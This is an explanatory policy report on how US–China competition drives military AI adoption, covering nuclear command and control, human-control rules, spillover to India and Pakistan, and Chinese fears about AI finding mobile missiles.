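# US–China rivalry, military AI and its spread to other nuclear rivalries

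## Nuclear deterrence, military AI and how one rivalry can affect another

The United States and China are military rivals, and each government cites the other as a reason to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) in its armed forces more quickly. Both countries have nuclear weapons and are building some AI that is relevant to them, including software that searches satellite images for missile launchers, sensors that warn of an attack, programs that advise commanders, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Seven other states also have nuclear weapons, including the neighbours India and Pakistan, which fought a four-day conflict in May 2025. Analysts disagree about whether competition between the United States and China pushes such rivals to adopt military AI too, or whether they would arm in much the same way regardless.

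### Why the second strike matters

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. The threat works only if the victim could still retaliate after being attacked. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A first strike requires counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than at cities.

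Manpreet Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, uses the economist Thomas Schelling's test of stability, which is that neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. A government that is unsure whether an attack is coming can then wait and see, because it will still be able to retaliate afterwards, and its rival gains nothing by rushing to attack.

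In a crisis, waiting becomes dangerous for both sides if state A believes that state B can find and destroy most of A's missiles. A then has a reason to launch them before it loses them, the "use them or lose them" incentive that Sethi (2024) describes in *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia*. B's leaders can work this out. Even if they had no plan to attack, they now face a rival with a motive to fire early, which gives them a motive to fire earlier still. This can happen even if neither side wants a war and A's belief is wrong.

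Short of launching first, a nervous government can raise its alert level, send out its mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding), or give field commanders authority to fire. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. These steps all make its force harder to disarm, but they also look like preparations for an attack to the other side and make mistakes harder to catch.

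Nuclear rivals can feel pressure to launch early even without AI. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda (2026) point to missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so the defender may feel pressed to launch before it arrives. Russia and the United States have cited this danger for decades as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. AI might add to the danger by making hidden forces easier to find, but an attacker would have to find nearly all of them, because a few surviving missiles can be enough for a terrible retaliation.

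### Six arsenals

How exposed a state feels depends a good deal on how many nuclear weapons it has and how it keeps them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table gives their estimates for the six states whose rivalries matter most here. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

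| State | Stockpile, January 2026 | Of which deployed | Declared policy on first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Keeps the option; its November 2024 doctrine appears to widen the conditions |
| China | 620 | 34 | No first use, reaffirmed in November 2025 |
| India | 190 | 12 | No first use |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | Doctrine includes first use of battlefield weapons against Indian conventional forces |
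| North Korea | 60 | none | A law of September 2022 allows first use |

Kristensen and Korda stress that the deployed figures for China and India are very uncertain. No first use is a declared policy of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and outsiders cannot verify it in peacetime. Scholars doubt that India or China would keep to the pledge in a war. But a state that does intend to keep it relies more on its second-strike capability than other states do, because it has promised not to strike first. Anything that threatens to expose its launchers therefore threatens the capability its strategy depends on.

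Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, even against AI-assisted attack (*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, 2025). They are less confident about small forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The American version has about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). In peacetime much of the work is routine. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists maintenance, training and planning alongside monitoring and decision-making.

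A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, five steps have to happen in that time.

Detecting an attack is the first step in deciding whether to retaliate. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. The American and Russian systems require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before anyone authorises retaliation. AI could help distinguish a real launch from sunlight or a fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* identifies early-warning sensors and decision-support tools as the first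 parts of the American system where AI will be used.

In the assessment step, officers judge whether the warning is genuine, how large the attack is and where it is heading. Software can merge data from many sensors and calculate impact points, and may do this very well because missiles obey physical laws. But assessment can also depend on judging what an enemy would plausibly do. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of American missiles and chose not to report it as an attack, partly because, as he later explained, nobody would start a war with only five. Chernavskikh and Palayer doubt that current AI can make such judgements reliably.

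Next the leader consults advisers, who explain the situation and the options. AI would be used at this step as a decision-support system, software that gathers and ranks information or proposes options but leaves the choice to a person. Some systems only describe the situation. Others forecast what the enemy will do next or recommend a course of action, and a recommendation is harder to disregard when time is short.

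According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military leaders may advise but must transmit and implement the order. Russia and France also rely on a single leader, while China may require a collective body to agree. "Human control" is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024, but governments have not agreed what it requires in practice.

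The last step is transmission, in which the order goes to the crews who launch the missiles, along with codes that prove it is genuine. AI could monitor the communications network for damage or intrusion and route messages around a broken link. This use is mostly harmless, although a fault at this step could block a valid order or cast doubt on it.

Analysts estimate that a president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide, after allowing for the time taken by sensors, communications and launch procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists more decision time for leaders among the ways AI could lower nuclear risk. Chernavskikh and Palayer fear that AI will instead reduce that time by speeding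 up warfare.

Faster software could give leaders more time to decide or less, depending on what sets the deadline. When a missile is in the air, its flight time fixes the deadline, so software that finishes an assessment two minutes sooner leaves the president two more minutes to decide. When commanders are trying to hit a launcher before it moves, faster software leaves both sides less time, because the other side speeds up in turn. The deadline is also partly a choice, since a country with missile submarines safely at sea can wait before responding. Some analysts outside the US government argue against keeping the option of prompt launch at all, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch.

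### Where AI meets nuclear forces

Surveys divide the subject differently. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, distinguishes between AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), AI that alters the nuclear balance, and AI in conventional systems entangled with nuclear ones. Chernavskikh and Palayer put delivery vehicles in their own category, citing Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself. For studying causes, it is more useful to separate AI inside NC3, AI in conventional systems that can threaten nuclear forces, and AI that shapes the information leaders see during a crisis, because the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

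The public evidence about NC3 is thin. Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, as Mishra and Reiner write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, so the presence of AI alone shows little. Modern machine learning close to the launch decision would be new. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many NC3 systems. They also report the working assumption that it mainly plays a supporting role, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Launch authority, targeting and crisis advice are thought to lie outside that role. This is an assumption about very secret systems, so confident claims either way are suspect.

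There is much better evidence from conventional forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia had around 67 nuclear-capable long-range bombers before 2025, and Kristensen and Korda count about 60 after that year's drone attacks. A country without nuclear weapons was therefore able to destroy part of a nuclear force, and this did not require anyone to use AI in nuclear launch decisions. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

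Conventional strikes are more dangerous because nuclear and conventional forces overlap. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an observer cannot tell which one is loaded. An army that uses AI to find conventional launchers may unintentionally destroy nuclear ones, and the other side may mistake this for the start of a first strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because one side's actions have an unintended effect on the other.

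AI can also influence a nuclear decision indirectly, through the maps, summaries and forecasts that ordinary military staffs give a leader. The familiar hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that people may fail to check even a system they fully understand when time is short or the data are too complex. A president could therefore keep full legal control over the launch decision after software had already determined what the president believed about the attack, and a rule that a person must decide would not prevent this.

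### The chain from Washington to Islamabad

If AI in one country makes another feel exposed, the second will respond, and its response may alarm a third. The political scientist Debak Das makes this argument about nuclear weapons generally. His *Cascades of Competition* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with the United States, which is modernising its arsenal with both Russia and China in mind. In 2023 a bipartisan US commission recommended a larger arsenal in case China fielded enough accurate missiles to threaten American nuclear forces.

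China is building about 350 new silos in response to American forces and improving American missile defences, and may have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. India is responding to China in turn. Most of India's deployed nuclear force can already reach all of Pakistan, so its newer missiles, such as the Agni-V with a range of 5,000 kilometres, are meant for Chinese targets. Pakistan then sees India pulling ahead and diversifies its own forces.

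States can pass on the effects of a rivalry without considering the whole sequence. Pakistan, for example, can respond only to India and still be affected by a decision made in Washington. In Das's account, each state is mainly trying to keep up, and it is not clear that any of them seeks superiority. He adds that AUKUS, the agreement under which the United States and Britain share nuclear submarine technology with Australia, intensifies the pattern.

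Some of these links are stronger than others. India has its own dispute with China, unrelated to the United States, over a border where at least twenty Indian soldiers have died since the clashes of June 2020. Das himself treats that border threat as a leading cause of the changes in India's forces. The link from India to Pakistan is hard to see in recent warhead estimates. Sethi put each country at about 170 warheads in 2024. By January 2026 the estimate for India had risen to 190, while Pakistan's was still 170. These figures are rough and cover a short period, and Kristensen and Korda expect Pakistan's arsenal to grow. The figures are consistent with a slow response by Pakistan, a response that appears first in missiles, or no response.

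Moreover, Das writes about warheads, missiles and submarines. The claim that AI spreads along the same path needs separate evidence.

The opposing view is that the rivalry between India and Pakistan does not depend on outside pressure. Sethi, who writes from New Delhi, attributes their crises to disputed territory and to attacks by armed groups that India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring. She attributes Pakistan's reliance on nuclear weapons to India's stronger conventional forces. Pakistan has made similar accusations of terrorism against India, so her account is partisan in places. But General Khalid Kidwai, an architect of Pakistan's nuclear doctrine, supports the central point. He explained the short-range Nasr missile as a response to people on the Indian side who were looking for room to fight a conventional war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. His concern about Indian troops and tanks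 has little to do with an Indian missile built to reach Beijing.

The history also fits this view. In 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in Kashmir. Sethi reports that the India–Pakistan rivalry is commonly judged less stable than the India–China one, mainly because of cross-border attacks.

Still, a rivalry with its own causes can take its pace or tools from elsewhere. Sethi accepts that China's faster warhead production could draw in its neighbours, and Das treats the India–Pakistan contest as having its own dynamic, separate from the cascade. They disagree on the narrower question of how much of a particular change, such as a new missile or targeting program, would exist if the United States and China were not competing.

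### Four channels and three tests

Spillover is a change in one pair of rivals caused at least partly by competition between another pair. It could occur through four channels.

- **Response to a threat.** A state arms because a rival's new forces endanger it, as in Das's cascade.
- **Supply of technology.** A competing power equips a partner. China's past nuclear and missile help to Pakistan shows how this works, and AUKUS is a case on the other side.
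- **Imitation.** A state copies what appears to work elsewhere, with or without a new threat.
- **Spread of rules, or of their absence.** Restraint between large powers gives others a model or an excuse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Imitation is the easiest of these to misread. Karim Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, reports that more than 90 countries and 65 non-state groups now operate drones or other uncrewed vehicles, and links the growing reliance on drones to their performance in war. A military that buys drones after watching the war in Ukraine is imitating Russia or Ukraine. The purchase counts as spillover from the US–China rivalry only if that rivalry helped to produce what the military copied.

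One of three tests for sorting such cases is timing, or whether the supposed cause came early enough, given the years it takes to develop a weapon. India displayed the Agni-V at a parade in New Delhi in 2013. The United States formally made great-power competition the organising principle of its security policy in 2017, though Haggag notes that some date the rivalry from the American "pivot to Asia" in 2011. If the rivalry began in 2017, it cannot have produced the missile. A 2011 start also fits poorly, because long-range missiles take many years to design.

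A government's stated reason for a military program, meaning what it says it is responding to, is useful evidence but easy to abuse, because citing a frightening rival helps to win a budget and secrecy hides other motives. Hardware can be used to partly check the stated reason. India has little need for a missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres against Pakistan, so its stated concern with China is credible in that case. Software can't be checked this way, because a program that picks out launchers in satellite images can be used against either neighbour.

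The last test, whether the change would have happened anyway, is the hardest to apply. Kristensen and Korda list several ordinary reasons why states modernise: ageing equipment, military demand for new capabilities, corporate lobbying, media hype and the loss of treaty limits. They rank these below the desire to keep a secure second strike against a rival's improvements. AI adds another reason, since civilian industry is developing it quickly and any competent military would take an interest. The best evidence is therefore a change that came sooner, was larger or had a different aim than the state's own needs would explain.

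## The United States: AI in nuclear command and the argument from China

The US government publishes more about AI in its nuclear forces than China or India does, so the American case is the easiest to check. Most of the AI it has disclosed is used for maintenance, engineering and office work related to the weapons. Much less is public about AI's role in the warnings and advice that would reach a president. American officials cite China as a reason to adopt military AI faster, but they are usually talking about the armed forces as a whole.

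### What is in service and what is only possible

Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for SIPRI, surveys official documents, technical journals and press reports. Some of her American entries are systems where an Air Force office sees only potential for AI. The table sorts her entries by how firm the evidence is. The cybersecurity entry comes from Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

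| Function | In use, on trial or under way | Planned, or only listed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Warning data | No named system | Faster sorting of sensor data under the Pentagon's joint command strategy |
| Communications | No clear case | AI in very-low-frequency receivers, aircrew terminals and presidential voice conferencing |
| Cybersecurity | Work on protecting NC3 | |
| Maintenance | Drones that scan the surface of B-52 bombers | |
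| Planning | Reported data analysis for B-52 missions | AI support for decisions at Strategic Command |
| Stockpile science | Warhead modelling and simulation; OpenAI's models at national laboratories | Wider research use under the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 |

Missile warning matters most in a crisis but has the least public documentation. The closest thing to a programme is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services. Its three parts are called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to the second, where software takes in and organises information so that commanders can decide faster (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Official policy is therefore to connect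 nuclear command to a network that relies on AI, though this does not prove that AI handles missile warnings today. Progress may also be slow. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide investment in the project and measure progress.

The communications entries come mostly from a list kept by the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. Saalman also counts a transportable unit associated with the B-52, which combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link and can withstand an electromagnetic pulse. It is unclear from her description what the AI in the unit does.

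Scharre and Depp say work on AI has continued in NC3 cybersecurity. AI is also part of the cyber threat, because models that find software flaws can help intruders as well as defenders. In August 2026 the Trump administration discussed with AI companies a review of new models for several dangers, including risks to communications networks linked to nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting.

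Claims about AI in US nuclear forces are better supported for bombers than for missiles. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident II, and the land-based Minuteman III's navigation system is sophisticated but does not learn or adapt. For the B-52 bomber, companies have supplied drones that inspect the aircraft's skin, and in 2023 the Air Force announced plans to fit it with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman thinks the B-2 bomber probably has similar tools because it has similar needs, which is reasonable but still a guess.

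The US government is most open about AI in warhead science. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the warheads, published an AI strategy in March 2024. The agency wants to use machine learning to discover materials, speed up design and production, compare inspection data with simulations, and monitor the stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models. It also agreed to work with Microsoft to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The nuclear part of that partnership concerns reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. Neither the partnership nor the NNSA's planned work is closely connected to launch decisions.

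Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has gone further in describing what it wants. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", a much more ambitious aim than bomber maintenance. He also said that it needed more data scientists, and that new engineering tools could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML stands for machine learning). Presumably, then, Strategic Command had not yet adopted AI in that architecture.

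### The rules on human decisions

American policy on AI and nuclear launch is recent. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy did not mention nuclear uses. In April 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* traces the sentence to officials who wanted some language on AI after several years of debate in think tanks and universities. They put it in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation.

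The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the information behind it. But the promise doesn't specify which actions are critical or what the person in the loop has to do. An officer is in the loop whether they work through the raw sensor data or have two minutes to approve a computer's assessment.

The promise is also only policy, so a president can drop it. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025. Saalman found in February 2026 that the administration had neither reaffirmed the 2022 sentence in a new review nor explicitly overturned it. However, Cotton repeated the sentence almost word for word in his 2025 testimony, two months into Trump's second term.

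A bipartisan 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It never got out of committee, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists it as dead in January 2025.

The more promising route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, which Congress nearly always passes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025. Many aim to speed up adoption, and none of the five that the paper identifies as most important for oversight concerns nuclear launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act's main nuclear provisions deal with missile numbers, bombers and delivery dates.

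In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill a few days earlier, so AI could still help choose targets as long as a person decided whether to fire. The House passed its own bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The committee's ban will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes it.

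Even then it would change little at first, since no American official is publicly asking for a machine that can launch missiles. It would matter more if a future administration wanted to drop the 2022 promise and had to ask Congress first.

The standard for conventional weapons is looser. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must judge the situation and decide to deploy the weapon but need not control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon may operate by itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft the directive, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop" because the word suggests someone supervising the weapon all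 the way to impact. In October 2023, a State Department advisory board similarly urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for conventional weapons, since ordinary guided munitions already steer themselves after launch.

That argument is sensible for guided munitions, but some equipment has both conventional and nuclear roles, which makes the two standards hard to separate. AI agents have flown an experimental drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in formation with the F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. A conventional strike on a missile launcher would also come under the looser standard, even if the launcher turned out to hold a nuclear missile.

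Under the directive, senior officials can also ask to skip the usual reviews of an autonomous weapon when there is an "urgent military need". The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of granting such a waiver. The Senate's 2027 draft would also require a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of how it selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The 2027 budget request includes a two-thirds cut to the Pentagon office that would test the systems.

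### China as the reason to hurry

In January 2025, his first week back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI as a barrier to American leadership. That order had included work on the danger that AI could help people develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In July 2025 the administration released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan acknowledges that AI may create new security risks, including in nuclear weapons development, but Saalman reads it as putting competitiveness ahead of regulation.

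The administration's rules on computer chips leave little doubt that it sees China as the rival. In May 2025 it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. It also rescinded a Biden rule that had tightened export controls on advanced chips and models, citing the burden on American companies. The race with China and the wishes of American industry often favor the same policy, so it is hard to know how much each influences the administration's decisions.

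The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, is blunter. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth telling the department that "speed wins" and that being too slow is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend). Both lines imply a competitor, though neither names a country, because moving too slowly is a risk only if somebody else is moving faster.

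On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Congress has given the Pentagon longer to assess models. The 2026 act sets a deadline of June 2027 for finishing a standard method for assessing AI models and January 2028 for assessing the major systems the Pentagon already uses, by which time new models will have been released and replaced.

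Congress also uses the argument from China, sometimes implicitly. The 2026 act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI and to study what America's adversaries might do with it. The law does not name China, but Basumallik and colleagues think China is probably the main concern. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested a focus on competition with China.

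The budget documents name other adversaries besides China. The administration requested $1.15 trillion for national defence in fiscal year 2027, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) puts at 28% above the amount Congress authorised for 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the committee's version of the Pentagon's share, about $1.07 trillion, by citing "increasingly aligned adversaries" and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also criticises low munitions stocks and slow purchasing.

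These totals cover salaries, fuel and ships as well as software, so they cannot show how much AI spending resulted from the argument from China. The nuclear totals have the same limitation. Congress authorised nearly $30 billion for selected nuclear weapons programmes in fiscal year 2026, and some of the decisions behind that spending clearly had domestic motives. Since fiscal year 2017, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. The Federation of American Scientists calls that number arbitrary and attributes it to members of Congress who wanted to protect the missile programme.

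The Pentagon's demand for speed has come into conflict with limits set by one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth that the company would not supply the military without assurances that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company had started with 25 pages of restrictions, but Hegseth's department found even these two unacceptable. The dispute became public in February 2026.

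In mid-July the Air Force ordered large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the Pentagon told them they did not have to do so immediately, although a court ruling could reverse this. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. It used the model on American military networks and also to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. ChinaTechNews.com reported that a recently departed senior official had compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". American experts estimate that China's leading models are about six months behind, or less.

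The episode suggests that competition can weaken the limits a supplier sets but can also protect the supplier. The Pentagon did not want to accept Anthropic's conditions, but part of the government did not want to give up the company's best model. Neither condition concerned nuclear command, so the dispute is evidence about military AI in general.

### How far restraint goes

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's work to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. The US military has used AI in recent operations, notably for intelligence and planning in Iran. The Pentagon's priorities suggest that the argument from China is not driving AI adoption in nuclear command as strongly as in other parts of the armed forces.

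John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, went further in the Arms Control Association's journal in September 2025, writing that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, or with Kristensen and Korda's view that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems. The accounts are compatible only if "directly" covers the handling of warnings and launch orders but not maintenance and network security. On that reading, nuclear states are restraining their use of AI mainly in functions close to the launch decision.

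Shanahan himself doubts this is enough. The Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could. In one possible case, image-recognition software counts the missile launchers leaving a base. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the count along with other reports, and a planner uses the summary to draft options. The president then hears that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. Nobody in this case has put AI into nuclear command, and the people giving the briefing may not know that software produced the count. If the software mistook fuel trucks for launchers, each later step makes the wrong count look more reliable.

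Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Without such disclosure, the 2022 promise about "informing" the president is hard to keep, because nobody can tell which information it covers.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries more about the options AI gives commanders than about the facts it gives them. An algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out an unusual solution a person would have thought of. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, also writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. His concern about menus does not depend on this claim, which goes further than the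 public evidence for the United States. Scharre and Depp describe a much slower process.

Nobody has documented a case in which AI misled an American president's nuclear advisers. People worry that it could because of known weaknesses in the software and its users. But the military has begun using AI in work that could influence the advice a president receives. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects to speed up the use of generative AI across 15 kinds of work, including command and control and decision support, and its planners have since used AI in a real conflict.

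### Which programmes answer China

The use of AI in maintenance and warhead science has little to do with China. The B-52s in service date from the early 1960s and need careful inspection whoever the enemy is. The NNSA's stated reasons for using AI are longevity, reliability, cost and faster production. Cotton gave a similar reason for the command system in 2024. TechSpot reported him as saying that Strategic Command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to help modernise NC3. A country with old equipment and a large software industry would adopt most of these uses of AI even without a Chinese rival.

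Strategic Command would want faster and more reliable handling of missile warnings even if China's arsenal had stayed small. Russia alone is reason enough, since it has far more deployed warheads than China, and the American warning system was developed in response to the Soviet threat. China does make the task harder, because more possible attackers means more data to sort. The 2022 posture review forecast that by 2030 the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers as competitors.

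The timing of generative AI suggests that industry drove its adoption. The Pentagon's pilots came two years after ChatGPT appeared, and the laboratories' agreement with OpenAI came a month after the pilots. Great-power competition had been official policy since 2017, so it cannot explain why these tools arrived only once companies had them to sell.

Competition with China better explains the haste. The revoked safeguards, Hegseth's memo and the 120-day order all date from 2025 and 2026, when American officials believed their lead was small and the administration presented its policy as a race. The administration might have cut regulation anyway, since it also complained of the burden on companies. But fear of falling behind, unlike a wish to help business, explains why a defence secretary would tell his own department to tolerate imperfect alignment.

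One American proposal responds to the AI a rival might have. In a 2024 paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman cites, the analyst Christenson warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose US missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force that is hardest to find. The paper's subtitle refers to a "two-peer environment", meaning Russia and China together. Christenson suggested that the United States consider putting some of its intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers. The Pentagon has not adopted the idea, and mobile launchers would also have to hide from sensors and from software that searches the sensors' images.

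## Finding mobile missiles: China's fear and the arithmetic behind it

China keeps a good part of its nuclear force on mobile launchers, so whether software can find them is a more urgent question in Beijing than in Washington. Chinese military researchers have been writing about it for years. Some of their fears concern secret American capabilities that outsiders cannot judge, but much of the problem is simple arithmetic about distances, error rates and numbers of launchers.

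### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. The central worry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for those missiles to survive. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, adds a second worry about deception. Two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of the danger that AI will amplify false data.

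Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that if the United States built AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems, a process that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes could take 90 seconds or less.

This speed threatens China if it shortens the hunt for a launcher, but not if it gives a president more time to respond to incoming missiles. The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes is close to the flight time of a missile aimed at the United States, which suggests that the two researchers mean the president's decision. However, their fear makes more sense if they mean the hunt.

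Two civilian scholars in Shanghai, Ding and Jiang (2025), cite a similar number in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of American AI armament on US–China strategic stability"). They report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use the figure in a passage on nuclear crises, but they don't indicate that the team was working on nuclear decisions. Their source is a 2020 article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*.

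The fear of losing mobile launchers is older than today's AI. In August 2018, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a report on why people worry about AI and international security. They wrote that China and Russia increasingly worry that American technology for tracking mobile launchers will threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity" (translated by Su, Wan and colleagues in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). They were describing a future danger. The English notice of their report, Tsinghua CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), describes AI as still "weak", meaning a program can do only one task.

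In Saalman's account, they also argue that AI can weaken a country's deterrent without destroying it completely, by making retaliation less credible. Stealthy uncrewed weapons would let an attacker strike with less risk. Leaders who felt exposed would then face pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence. In the resulting arms race, they might field unsafe AI.

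In the same report, however, Chen and Zhu wrote that the problem is not "completely unsolvable" and gave the example of strengthening missile silos so that more of them survive a first strike. They also thought better reconnaissance could calm a crisis by giving governments that don't trust each other more reliable information.

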